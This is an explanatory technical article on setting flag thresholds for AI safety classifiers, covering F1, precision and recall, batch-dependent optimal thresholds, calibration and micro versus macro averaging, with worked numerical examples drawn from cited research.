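# Setting flag thresholds for AI safety classifiers: F1, batches of traffic and individual decisions

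## What does a flag threshold decide?

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a message, a reply or a whole exchange is to be harmful under a stated policy. AI developers run these classifiers alongside their chatbots and other language models. The score is a number, typically between 0 and 1. To act on it, the developer picks a flag threshold. The classifier flags every item that scores at or above the threshold and lets the rest pass.

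OpenAI's guide *Moderation* describes a free classifier for developers that gives each item a score and a true-or-false flag for each category of harm. In one example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the classifier flags it only for violence. A developer who worries more about gore could ignore the built-in flag and set a lower threshold for the graphic-violence score.

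Developers give their classifiers different text to read. OpenAI's classifier scores the user's prompt and the model's reply separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that read a reply together with its prompt, because some replies look innocent on their own. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses the whole conversation after each of its own replies and attaches a priority score for human review.

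Flags also have very different consequences. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, a first classifier that takes little compute checks all traffic, and its flag only sends the exchange to a second classifier that is more accurate but takes more compute. A flag from the second classifier leads to a refusal. In one version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage, which is tolerable for a second check but would be far too high for refusals. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* explains that a request declined by a classifier comes back as a normal response marked "refusal", and that the same request sent to another Claude model will usually get an answer. The self-assessment flag marks conversations for offline review without blocking anything, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

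Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. Lowering it catches some harmful messages that the classifier would have missed but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. A threshold could avoid both errors only if every harmful message scored higher than every harmless one, and real classifiers don't separate the two that cleanly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a "safety margin" for one of its Claude models. The company deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably benign, so that a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

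### The four counts

To say anything precise about this trade, one needs a batch (the set of messages over which someone computes a metric or chooses a threshold) and a verdict on each message in it. Suppose a batch holds 1,000 messages, and careful human labelling finds 20 of them truly harmful. At some threshold an invented classifier gives these results:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
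| Flagged | 16 true positives (TP) | 24 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 4 false negatives (FN) | 956 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures all come from these four cells:

- Prevalence is the share of messages that are truly harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- The flag rate is the share of all messages that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly: 40 of 1,000, or 4%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly harmful, TP / (TP + FP): 16 of 40, or 0.40.
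- Recall is the share of truly harmful messages that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN): 16 of 20, or 0.80.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags, FP / (FP + TN): 24 of 980, or about 2.4%.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. Here the classifier has a low false positive rate, since it flags only one harmless message in forty. But its precision is also low, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by so much that most of its flags are wrong.

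A developer can read the flag rate off the logs without knowing which messages were truly harmful. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or five exchanges in every ten thousand, counting both correct and mistaken flags. The other measures need labels, which are often second-hand. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a 1% false positive rate. The 78% is recall measured against the stronger classifier's verdicts, so harmful conversations that both systems miss don't lower it.

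A calibrated score equals the probability that a message is harmful, so 30% of messages scored 0.3 are harmful. A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily calibrated. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence, and warns developers that rules built on them may need recalibration as the company upgrades the underlying model. An uncalibrated classifier can still rank messages well, with the worst at the top, but a threshold of 0.3 on its scores can't be read as "flag when the probability of harm is at least 30%".

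A classifier's ranking limits what any threshold can achieve. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category of harm. This curve plots the precision and recall that a classifier reaches at every possible threshold, and the area is 1 for a perfect ranking. The areas range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Developers therefore have much worse combinations of precision and recall to choose from when they set a threshold for threatening harassment than when they set one for sexual content.

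### F1 and the rare class

Precision and recall usually pull against each other, and two numbers make it awkward to say which of two thresholds is better. F1 folds them into one. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, define it as the harmonic mean of precision and recall and rewrite it in terms of the counts:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

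For the table above, F1 is 32 / 60, or 0.53. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 messages would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. The ordinary average of those is 0.51, while F1 is 0.04.

F1 comes from the study of search engines. In *Evaluation*, a chapter of his textbook *Information Retrieval*, Keith van Rijsbergen started from the same kind of table, with "relevant" in place of harmful and "retrieved" in place of flagged. Researchers in the field already wanted a single figure for ranking whole systems. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces F1 to the 1979 edition of the textbook, where van Rijsbergen developed a measure with an adjustable weight for how much more a user cares about recall than precision. F1 is the version with equal weights. The name dates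 from 1992, when Nancy Chinchor adopted the measure for a conference on extracting information from text, apparently after somebody mistook a different function in the book for it.

Someone searching a library cares about finding the relevant documents, not about how many irrelevant ones the system correctly left out. For the same reason, people adopted F1 for other tasks where the class of interest is rare. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, is nearly useless for such tasks. The classifier in the table gets 972 messages right, an accuracy of 97.2%. A classifier that never flags anything gets 980 right, so it has a higher accuracy, 98%, even though its F1 is zero.

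F1 avoids this problem by leaving true negatives out of its formula, so it counts false alarms but not correctly passed harmless messages. Suppose we add 9,000 harmless messages to the batch and the classifier correctly passes every one. The false positive rate drops from 2.4% to 0.24%, so a harmless message is now a tenth as likely to be flagged, but F1 stays at 0.53. (Extra harmless traffic normally brings extra false alarms, which lower F1.) Christen and colleagues consider F1 inappropriate for problems where correct and incorrect decisions matter in both classes, and deciding which requests to refuse seems to be one of them.

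The F1 formula also contains a judgement about how much a missed harmful message matters compared with a false alarm. Suppose the developer raises the threshold, so that true positives fall from 16 to 12 and false positives from 24 to 6. Recall drops to 0.60, precision climbs to 0.67, and F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.63. The higher threshold is better by F1, and the threshold that maximises F1 may be higher still. But four more harmful messages get through in exchange for 18 fewer false alarms. That trade-off is probably terrible if the flag stops instructions for a nerve agent and probably fine if it hides rude jokes, yet F1 is the same in both cases.

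### Two days of traffic

F1 is also non-decomposable, which matters a great deal for thresholds. *Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (Natarajan, Koyejo and colleagues, 2015) uses this term for a metric whose value on a set of examples does not break down into a sum of values for the separate examples. Accuracy does break down this way, because each message scores 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and accuracy is the average of those scores.

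Two days of traffic show the difference. On day 1, the classifier flags all nine harmful messages and one harmless one. On day 2, it flags the only harmful message and nine harmless ones.

- Day 1: TP 9, FP 1, FN 0, so F1 = 18 / 19 = 0.947.
- Day 2: TP 1, FP 9, FN 0, so F1 = 2 / 11 = 0.182.
- The average of the two daily figures is 0.565.
- Both days pooled: TP 10, FP 10, FN 0, so F1 = 20 / 30 = 0.667.

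So a weekly report could give 0.565 or 0.667 for the same twenty flags, and the arithmetic would be correct both times. With accuracy the question doesn't come up. If each day has 1,000 messages, the classifier is right on 999 and then on 991. The average of 99.9% and 99.1% is 99.5%, and 1,990 correct out of 2,000 is also 99.5%. (For days of unequal size, one weights each day by its number of messages.)

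The pooled F1 is also a weighted average of the daily figures. The weights are the denominators, 19 and 11, each of which is the number of messages flagged that day plus the number truly harmful. A day's weight therefore depends on how many flags the classifier raised, which is part of the behaviour F1 is supposed to measure. For the same reason, the effect of a single mistake on F1 varies. One more false alarm would lower the day's F1 by 0.047 on day 1 but by only 0.015 on day 2, because F1 was already low that day. The same mistake would lower accuracy by 0.001 on either day.

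Real test results show gaps of similar size. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, tested a text classifier on 1,504 documents, of which 15 belonged to the class of interest. They split the documents into four parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other three. F1 on the four parts was 100%, 89%, 38% and 50%, which averages to 69%. Computing F1 from the pooled counts gave 58%, and computing it from the average precision and average recall gave 73%. The average F1 is higher than the pooled F1 here but lower in the two-day example, so no simple correction converts one into the other. Forman and Scholz found all three calculations in published work, and most papers didn't specify which one they used.

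Quiet periods make this worse, because on a day with no harmful messages and no flags, F1 is zero divided by zero. A single false alarm on such a day makes it zero. Software has to handle the undefined cases somehow, and the choice can change the reported score. In another test by Forman and Scholz, the classifier flagged nothing in one of the four parts, although that part contained documents it should have found. Counting the part as zero gave an average F1 of 69% or less by any averaging method, while leaving it out gave about 90%.

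### Three meanings of "batch"

If the value of a flag depends on the batch around it, it matters what "batch" means, and people use the word for at least three things.

In most theoretical work, a "batch" is a test set or something like it. Lipton and colleagues use the word for a collection of examples that a classifier scores together. When a developer chooses a threshold on such a batch, the batch is finite and labelled, so the developer can compute F1 at every candidate threshold and keep the best one.

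A batch can also be a period of live traffic, such as a day or an hour. Nobody has labelled this traffic when the flags go out, and its prevalence may be very different from the test set's. Christen and colleagues point out that one can rank a known, finite set of items and pick the highest-scoring few per cent, but that this doesn't work for items that have yet to arrive. A team that reviews conversations offline can rank a whole day's traffic once the day is over, but a classifier that refuses requests has to decide on each message as it arrives, before the rest of the day's traffic has come in.

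A mini-batch is a small random sample of examples, often a few dozen or a few hundred, from which a training algorithm computes one adjustment to the model. Flags computed on a mini-batch never reach users. But small mini-batches make it harder to train a classifier directly on F1, because at a prevalence of 2%, a mini-batch of 32 messages contains no harmful messages about half the time.

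## Which threshold gives the highest F1?

Trying every threshold on a labelled batch finds the one with the highest F1. If the scores are calibrated, that threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can achieve. Lipton and colleagues derive this from a more general result that also covers uncalibrated scores. Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues (2013) had already derived the calibrated case in *Beyond Fano's Inequality*, but in a more complicated way.

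### Flagging one more group

Suppose the developer has decided whether to flag each message except those in a small group with almost identical scores. Let tp, fp and fn be the true positives, false positives and false negatives among the decided messages, as shares of the whole batch. Harmful messages in the undecided group make up a share h of the batch, and harmless ones make up a share g.

If the developer flags the group, h joins the true positives and g joins the false positives:

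$$F_{\text{flag}} = \frac{2(tp + h)}{2(tp + h) + fp + g + fn}$$

If the developer passes the group, h joins the false negatives. The harmless share g joins the true negatives, which F1 ignores:

$$F_{\text{pass}} = \frac{2tp}{2tp + fp + fn + h}$$

Flagging is at least as good when the first fraction is at least as large as the second. Cross-multiplying and cancelling gives

$$\frac{h}{g} \ge \frac{tp}{tp + fp + fn + h}$$

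As the group shrinks, the h on the right becomes negligible. What remains there is the Jaccard index, J = tp / (tp + fp + fn). Among messages that are flagged, harmful or both, J is the share that are both. Lipton and colleagues write the left side in terms of the prevalence b and how common the score s is in each class:

$$\frac{b \cdot p(s \mid \text{harmful})}{(1-b) \cdot p(s \mid \text{harmless})} \ge J$$

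Here J belongs to the best rule as a whole, after the developer has settled every group. So the left side depends on the messages with score s, and the right side depends on how well the classifier does on the entire batch. (In a rule derived from the costs of errors, the right side would be a constant.)

With calibrated scores, a fraction s of the messages with score s are harmful, so h/g is simply s / (1 − s). The condition becomes

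$$\frac{s}{1-s} \ge \frac{tp}{tp + fp + fn} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s \ge \frac{tp}{2tp + fp + fn} = \frac{F^*}{2}$$

where F* is the best achievable F1. A message gets a flag if and only if its score is at least F*/2. (At exact equality, either choice gives the same F1.)

Ye, Chai and colleagues proved in *Optimizing F-Measures* (2012) that no classifier has a higher F1 than the best threshold on the true probability of harm. Their result covers rules that don't use a threshold, which the argument above may not rule out because it changes only one group at a time. A proof in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) helps explain why. Among all rules with the same recall, a cut-off on the likelihood ratio has the lowest false positive rate. Fewer false positives at the same recall mean higher precision, and therefore higher F1.

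### Batch A

Suppose Batch A contains ten messages with calibrated scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The scores add up to 3, so on average three of the messages are harmful. If the developer flags the top three, the expected number of true positives is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3.

Since the denominator of F1 is the number of flagged messages plus the number of harmful ones, a simple estimate of F1 for any choice of flags is

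$$F1 \approx \frac{2 \times \text{sum of flagged scores}}{\text{number flagged} + \text{sum of all scores}}$$

| Messages flagged | Sum of flagged scores | Calculation | Estimated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 1.7 | 3.4 / 5 | 0.680 |
| Top 3 | 2.3 | 4.6 / 6 | 0.767 |
| Top 4 | 2.6 | 5.2 / 7 | 0.743 |
| Top 5 | 2.8 | 5.6 / 8 | 0.700 |

Three flags are best. Half of 0.767 is 0.383, so the message at 0.6 gets a flag and the message at 0.3 passes.

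The table also shows where the "half" comes from. Flagging one more message with score s adds 2s to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. The fraction rises only if 2s is more than its current value, which means s is more than half that value, just as a student's average rises only if the next mark is above it. Going from two flags to three adds 1.2 to the top, which is more than 0.680, so F1 goes up. Going from three to four adds 0.6, which is less than 0.767, so F1 goes down.

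Ye and colleagues credit David Lewis with showing in 1995 that the set of flags with the highest expected F1 always consists of the highest-scoring messages, provided that whether one message is harmful is independent of the others. It is therefore enough to compare flagging no messages, the top one, the top two and so on, without trying combinations such as the first, fourth and sixth. For ten messages, this cuts the number of candidate sets from 1,024 to 11.

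The formula only approximates expected F1, because it divides one average by another, while expected F1 is the average of the fraction. Batch A could contain anywhere from zero to seven harmful messages, and F1 depends on how many. Ye and colleagues give an exact formula that weights the F1 of every combination of harmful messages caught and missed by its probability. It gives 0.685 for two flags, 0.758 for three and 0.728 for four. The approximation is off by up to 0.015 here, but three flags still give the highest expected F1.

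### Finding the threshold without knowing the best F1

The half-of-F1 rule looks circular, since one needs the best F1 to find the threshold and the threshold to find the best F1. Trying every cut-off, as in the table, gets around this. Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, uses an equation that gives the threshold θ directly:

$$\theta \cdot P(\text{harmful}) = E\big[(\text{score} - \theta)_+\big]$$

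The plus sign means that scores below θ count as zero, so the right side is the average amount by which scores exceed θ. As θ rises, the left side grows and the right side never does, so the equation has exactly one solution.

For Batch A, we can multiply both sides by ten and work with sums. If three messages lie above the threshold, the equation is 3θ = 2.3 − 3θ, which gives θ = 0.383. This is consistent, because exactly three scores are above 0.383. Assuming four messages instead gives 3θ = 2.6 − 4θ and θ = 0.371, which is inconsistent because the fourth message's score, 0.3, is below that threshold.

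With well-calibrated scores, the prevalence is the average score, so a developer could do this calculation on unlabelled traffic to find the threshold. Chzhen analyses a two-step method of this kind, which learns the probabilities from labelled examples and then sets the threshold on unlabelled ones. Extra unlabelled examples don't improve the rate at which the method approaches the best F1. Estimating the probabilities is the hard part, and it still requires labels.

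Any threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.6 would flag the same three messages in Batch A, so 0.383 isn't the only threshold that works. It is special because it equals half of F1. On a large batch with scores spread all along the scale, the threshold can move much less without lowering F1.

### The ceiling at 0.5

F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold that maximises it can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only for a perfect classifier. By contrast, a threshold of 0.5 always minimises the error rate, as Zhao and colleagues note. This holds however good the classifier is.

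So a developer who maximises F1 with calibrated scores will flag every message that is more likely harmful than not, and usually many that are probably harmless. The threshold is lower for worse classifiers. If the best achievable F1 is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1, and nine out of ten messages that score right at the threshold are harmless. This seems backwards when flagged requests are refused, since one might want a weak classifier to trigger fewer refusals.

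A developer who wants a different ceiling can change the metric. F-beta is van Rijsbergen's measure with the adjustable weight, here written β:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2 FN + FP}$$

F-beta gives more weight to recall at β = 2 and to precision at β = 0.5. Chzhen extends the threshold result to every β above zero. The optimal threshold is the best achievable F-beta divided by (1 + β²). (His paper leaves the factor 1 + β² out of the definition of F-beta, so there the threshold equals the best achievable F-beta.) The averaging argument from Batch A still works, because one more flag now adds (1 + β²)s to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom.

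| β | Highest possible threshold | Threshold for Batch A | Messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.618 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.383 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.165 | 5 |

All three rows use the same classifier and messages, but the last has more than twice as many flags as the first. With β = 0.5, even the message at 0.6 is not flagged. Choosing F1 means choosing the middle row, and I suspect few developers who report F1 have thought of it as a choice.

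### When every message gets the same score

The extreme case of the falling threshold is a classifier that has no useful information and gives every message the same score. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging every message then maximises expected F1, however rare harm is.

The proof is short. Take a batch of n messages, of which a are harmful, and flag c of them. Since the scores carry no information about which messages are harmful, a fraction a/n of the flagged ones will be harmful on average, so the expected number of true positives is ca/n. The denominator of F1 is c + a, which is fixed once c is fixed. Therefore

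$$E[F1] = \frac{2ca/n}{c + a} = \frac{2a}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + a/c}$$

As c grows, a/c shrinks and the whole expression rises. This holds for any number of harmful messages above zero. F1 is therefore highest at c = n, when we flag every message, and equals 2p / (1 + p), where p is the prevalence. The half-of-F1 rule gives the same result. Its threshold is half the maximum F1, or p / (1 + p), which is always less than p, so a calibrated score of p is above the threshold.

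This is a poor rule for rare harm. In the earlier batch of 1,000 messages with 20 harmful ones, flagging a random half gives an expected F1 of 0.0385 and about 490 false alarms, while flagging everything gives 0.0392 and 980 false alarms. Flagging everything scores higher by less than 0.001, although a system that refused every request would be useless. If a classifier can't tell harmful messages from harmless ones, it usually makes sense to switch it off and find a better one, but a classifier that never flags has an F1 of zero.

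Nobody would deploy a single classifier after seeing that its F1 was 0.04, but Lipton and colleagues found the problem in a system with many classifiers. They trained a model to tag biomedical articles with terms from a vocabulary of 26,853, and set a separate threshold for each term to maximise the average F1 across terms. To speed up training, they had compressed the text data in a way that could discard very rare words, which may be the only evidence for a rare term. The best F1 for "Humans" was 0.916, at a threshold of 0.458. The best F1 for "Platypus" was about 0.0005, so its threshold was about 0.0002. The system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

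This barely affected the average F1, because each useless term was one among thousands. A moderation system with a separate threshold for each category of harm could fail in the same way if its developer tuned the thresholds for average F1. If a category had few examples and a weak classifier, tuning would set its threshold near zero, and the classifier would flag a large share of harmless traffic.

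### When the scores are not calibrated

Every result here that gives a numerical value for the threshold assumes calibrated scores. Without calibration, half the maximum F1 is no longer the right threshold, however well the classifier ranks examples.

Suppose a second classifier ranks Batch A perfectly but reports the square root of each true probability. Its scores are 0.95, 0.89, 0.77, 0.55, 0.45, 0.32, 0.32, 0, 0 and 0. A developer who treats these scores as true probabilities and repeats the calculation will choose five flags, with an estimated F1 of 0.78 and a threshold of 0.39. With the true probabilities, five flags give only 0.70. Knowing the true best F1 of 0.767 wouldn't help, because a threshold of half of it, 0.383, flags the same five messages when applied to the inflated scores. Flagging only the best three requires a threshold above 0.55 and no higher than 0.77, which is over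 the supposed ceiling of 0.5.

Ye and colleagues prove more generally that if a score ranks messages in the same order as their true probabilities of harm, some threshold on that score achieves the best possible F1. The condition with the Jaccard index also still holds, because it depends on the share of messages at a given score that are really harmful, whatever the score's numerical value. However, a developer needs labels to use this condition.

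Real safety classifiers have this problem. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, with a dozen others, including Qwen3Guard. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked messages better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.898 against 0.845. But with both thresholds at 0.5, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 0.689 against 0.776 for LLaDA-Guard. An area of 0.898 is only possible if some threshold gives an F1 of at least 0.75, which means that much of Qwen3Guard's deficit came from using 0.5 as the threshold. Across the benchmarks, Qwen3Guard's calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.138, compared with 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard.

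*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a model that its developer had trained to return calibrated probabilities. The study tested the model on detecting failures such as sycophancy, deception and prompt injection. It ranked examples well for most of these failures, but its average probability didn't match the true prevalence in each benchmark, so a threshold that suited one benchmark didn't suit the next.

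One remedy is to recalibrate the scores with temperature scaling, which converts each score to log-odds, divides by a single number (the temperature) and converts back. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tried this on six overconfident general-purpose language models acting as moderators. It cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, with temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. Batch A's threshold of 0.383 corresponds to a raw score of 0.22 if the right temperature is 2.7, or 0.014 if it is 9.0. A developer who applied 0.383 to the raw scores would therefore miss many messages that should be flagged to maximize F1.

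Hu points out that temperature scaling doesn't change which messages the models flag. The models flag at 0.5, and temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5. At any other fixed threshold, the flags can change. Scaling never changes how the messages are ranked, so it can't fix a classifier that ranks them badly.

A single temperature may also fit badly at the ends of the scale. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested thresholds for deciding when to act on a model's answer without human review. In one case, a wrong action cost a hundred times as much as a review, so the theoretically best threshold was close to 1. Temperature scaling made that threshold perform worse, raising the cost per item from 0.83 to 1.01. I expect the same difficulty close to 0, where the F1 threshold for a rare and hard-to-detect harm would be.

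The other remedy is to leave the scores as they are and search for the best threshold on labelled data. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) does this for a group of small detectors, each trained on a different dataset. It finds the threshold with the highest F1 for each detector on held-out examples, shifts that detector's scores so that the threshold is 0.5, and then averages the shifted scores. The shift gives every detector the same threshold but doesn't calibrate the scores elsewhere on the scale.

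Developers probably can't use calibration error to decide when such a search is worth doing. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) found no useful relationship between calibration error and the gain from tuning in 540 tuning runs on tasks with a rare class. The type of model with by far the largest calibration error gained the least. Even perfectly calibrated scores benefit from tuning if the starting threshold is 0.5, because the best threshold is half of the F1 it achieves. Calibration error is also an average over all scores, while F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each message falls.

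Searching also has a weakness, because a threshold may get the highest F1 by luck. Lipton and colleagues show this with a classifier whose scores are random noise. In theory, the best choice is to flag everything. But if the top-scoring message in the labelled batch happens to be harmful, flagging only that message can give a higher F1. They calculate that this can happen until the batch has about (1 − p)/p² messages, where p is the prevalence of harmful messages. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, that is roughly a million messages. In their simulations with a million examples per run, the search tended to choose thresholds that flagged almost nothing when the prevalence was low enough.

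## Why can the same message be flagged in one batch and passed in another?

The threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best achievable F1, which depends on every score in the batch. So whether a message is flagged depends partly on the other messages in the batch. Lipton and colleagues call this the batch observation.

Their example is a message with a calibrated score of 0.1. If it has the highest score in its batch, and we assume for now that flagging nothing gives an F1 of zero, the best rule flags at least this message. Now suppose the same message is in a large batch where every other message scores 0.5. If the developer flags all the others, precision is about 0.5 and recall is about 1, so F1 is about 2/3. The best threshold is half of that F1, about 1/3, so the message at 0.1 passes.

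A large batch is needed only for F1 to equal 2/3. One other message scored 0.5 is enough to change the decision on a message scored 0.1. In a batch of just these two messages, flagging only the higher-scored one gives an expected F1 of 0.483, while flagging both gives 0.383.

David Lewis addressed this in a 1995 paper on programs that filter or sort text without a person checking each decision. According to *Thresholding a Ranked List*, he asked which measures have a single probability cut-off that works in every case, and proved that the F-measure doesn't have one. How a system should treat a document with a 50% chance of being relevant depends on how many documents have a higher chance. (The 50% example suits versions of F-beta that favour precision better than F1, whose threshold never exceeds 0.5.) Every batch has a best cut-off, because the best flags always go to the highest scores,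 but it varies between batches. Lipton and colleagues later worked out its value.

### Batch B

In Batch A, the message that scored 0.3 passed. Suppose Batch B also has ten messages, with scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The scores add up to 1, so on average one message is harmful.

| Messages flagged | Simple estimate of F1 | Exact expected F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.6 / 2 = 0.300 | 0.239 |
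| Top 2 | 1.0 / 3 = 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Top 3 | 1.2 / 4 = 0.300 | 0.258 |

Two flags are best on either calculation, so the message at 0.3 now gets a flag, and so does the one at 0.2.

With one flag, F1 is zero unless the message at 0.3 is harmful. If it is, F1 is 1 when no other message is harmful, 2/3 when the classifier misses one harmful message, 1/2 when it misses two, and so on. The average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.797, so the exact expected F1 is 0.3 × 0.797 = 0.239. The simple estimate is too high because it assumes the batch contains one harmful message, but when the message at 0.3 is harmful, the batch contains 1.7 on average.

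In Batch A, the three best flags were right 77% of the time, and also flagging a message with a 30% chance of being harmful would have lowered that rate. In Batch B, no message is more likely to be harmful than that one. So the message is flagged in Batch B but passed in Batch A, even though Batch A contains more harm.

The threshold depends on how well the classifier can pick out the harmful messages in the batch, as well as on prevalence. Ten messages that all score 0.3 contain as much expected harm as Batch A, but flagging all ten gives an F1 of about 6/13, or 0.46. The threshold is then 0.23, so every message gets flagged.

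The decision can also change if someone sends one more message. Suppose we add a message with a score of 0.9 to Batch B. Flagging only the new message gives an expected F1 of 0.654. Also flagging the message at 0.3 lowers this to 0.607, and adding the one at 0.2 lowers it to 0.552. So the messages at 0.3 and 0.2, which were both flagged before, now pass, although their scores haven't changed.

### When nothing in the batch is harmful

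The probability that batch B contains no harmful messages is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.331. If the classifier flags nothing in that case, F1 is 0/0, and someone has to decide what value to give it.

So far we have counted F1 as 0 when a batch has no harmful messages and the classifier flags nothing, which means that a classifier that flags nothing can never score above 0. But we could reasonably count it as 1, since the classifier made no mistakes. Flagging nothing in Batch B then scores 1 with probability 0.331 and 0 otherwise, so its expected F1 is 0.331. The expected scores for flagging one or more messages stay the same, because F1 is always defined once there is a flag. The highest of these is 0.278, so flagging nothing is now better and the message at 0.3 passes again. It would pass under any convention that scored a batch with no harmful messages and no flags above about 0.84.

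In Batch A, the choice of convention makes no difference, because the probability of no harmful messages is 0.004. In a large batch where harm is rare, that probability is about 0.37 if one harmful message is expected and 0.007 if five are. The convention therefore matters most for rare harms and short periods. For example, if 1 in 100,000 messages is harmful, an hour with 100,000 messages has one expected harmful message, as Batch B does.

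The F1 assigned to a batch with no harmful messages and no flags also matters for the message at 0.1. The preprint by Lipton and colleagues described the count formula for F1 as defined in every case. The published version, *Optimal Thresholding of Classifiers to Maximize F1 Measure* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014), notes that the formula is undefined when every message is a true negative, but doesn't assign a value. Suppose the message at 0.1 is alone in its batch. Flagging it gives an expected F1 of 0.1. Passing it gives 0 if a batch of only true negatives counts as 0, and 0.9 if it counts as 1. So the top message in a batch always gets a flag under the first convention, but not always under the second.

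Common software treats an undefined F1 as 0. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, its *f1_score* function returns 0 by default and issues a warning. A developer can change this value to 1 or "not a number", and the library leaves out "not a number" values when it averages F1 over several categories. PyTorch's *torcheval.metrics.BinaryF1Score* also converts an undefined F1 to 0. TorchMetrics' *F1 Score* sets the score for the affected category to 0 and warns that this may affect the overall score.

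Under these defaults, a category with no harmful examples in the test set gets an F1 of 0 whether the classifier flags nothing or everything. F1 therefore gives a developer tuning that category's threshold no reason to avoid false alarms. If flagging nothing is scored as 1 instead, a single false alarm lowers the category's F1 from 1 to 0.

A 2015 competition showed how much such a choice can matter, although its metric wasn't F1. TREC, a series of evaluations of search systems, tested programs that watched Twitter and pushed relevant posts to users' phones. On days when a topic had no relevant posts, a program scored 1 for that topic if it pushed nothing and 0 if it pushed anything. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2016) report in *The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems* that a program that never pushed anything would have scored 0.2471, and that most entries did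 not beat it. Some systems that pushed many relevant posts ranked below systems that pushed hardly any.

Tan and colleagues also rescored the entries with 0 for everyone on quiet days and found no discernible relationship between the two sets of scores. They could justify both conventions. Rewarding silence makes sense for users who don't want constant notifications, but a user can't tell whether a silent system was right, because she doesn't know what it could have sent. They also pointed out that the reward for silence creates a sharp jump in the score, which makes systems difficult to tune. Without studies of real users, they couldn't tell which version better matched what users wanted.

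For safety classifiers, scoring a quiet batch as 1 seems closer to what a developer wants, since most users would prefer not to have harmless requests refused. But in Batch B it means letting everything through, including a message with a 30% chance of being harmful. Neither convention accounts for how bad the harm would be.

### Each harm category can be its own batch

Most moderation systems score several categories of harm, and there are two common ways to combine them into a single F1. Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all categories and calculates F1 once. Lewis describes this in *Evaluating Text Categorization* as treating all decisions as a single group. Macro F1 calculates F1 for each category separately and averages the results.

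Lipton and colleagues point out that choosing between micro and macro F1 is like choosing thresholds for very different batches. All categories form one large batch under micro F1, whereas each category is its own batch under macro F1.

Suppose Batch A contains the harassment scores for ten messages and Batch B contains the weapons scores for the same ten. For macro F1, the developer finds the best threshold for each batch separately. For micro F1, she pools all twenty scores, which sum to 4, and finds one threshold for them. Flagging the three highest scores gives an estimated F1 of 4.6/7, or 0.657, and flagging a fourth lowers it to 5.2/8, or 0.650.

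| Thresholds tuned for | Harassment threshold | Weapons threshold | Harassment flags | Weapons flags | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 3 | 0 | 0.657 | 0.383 |
| Macro F1 | 0.383 | 0.167 | 3 | 2 | 0.622 | 0.550 |

When the system is tuned for micro F1, it never flags anything for weapons. Micro F1 pools the categories, so strong harassment flags raise the best threshold above the weapons scores, which are all low.

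Both categories have the same threshold in the first row because of a general result. *Consistent Classification with Generalized Metrics* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) proves that when a metric is micro-averaged, the best rule gives errors the same weights in every category. With calibrated scores, this means one common threshold. The result holds even when the categories are strongly correlated, as harassment and threats presumably are.

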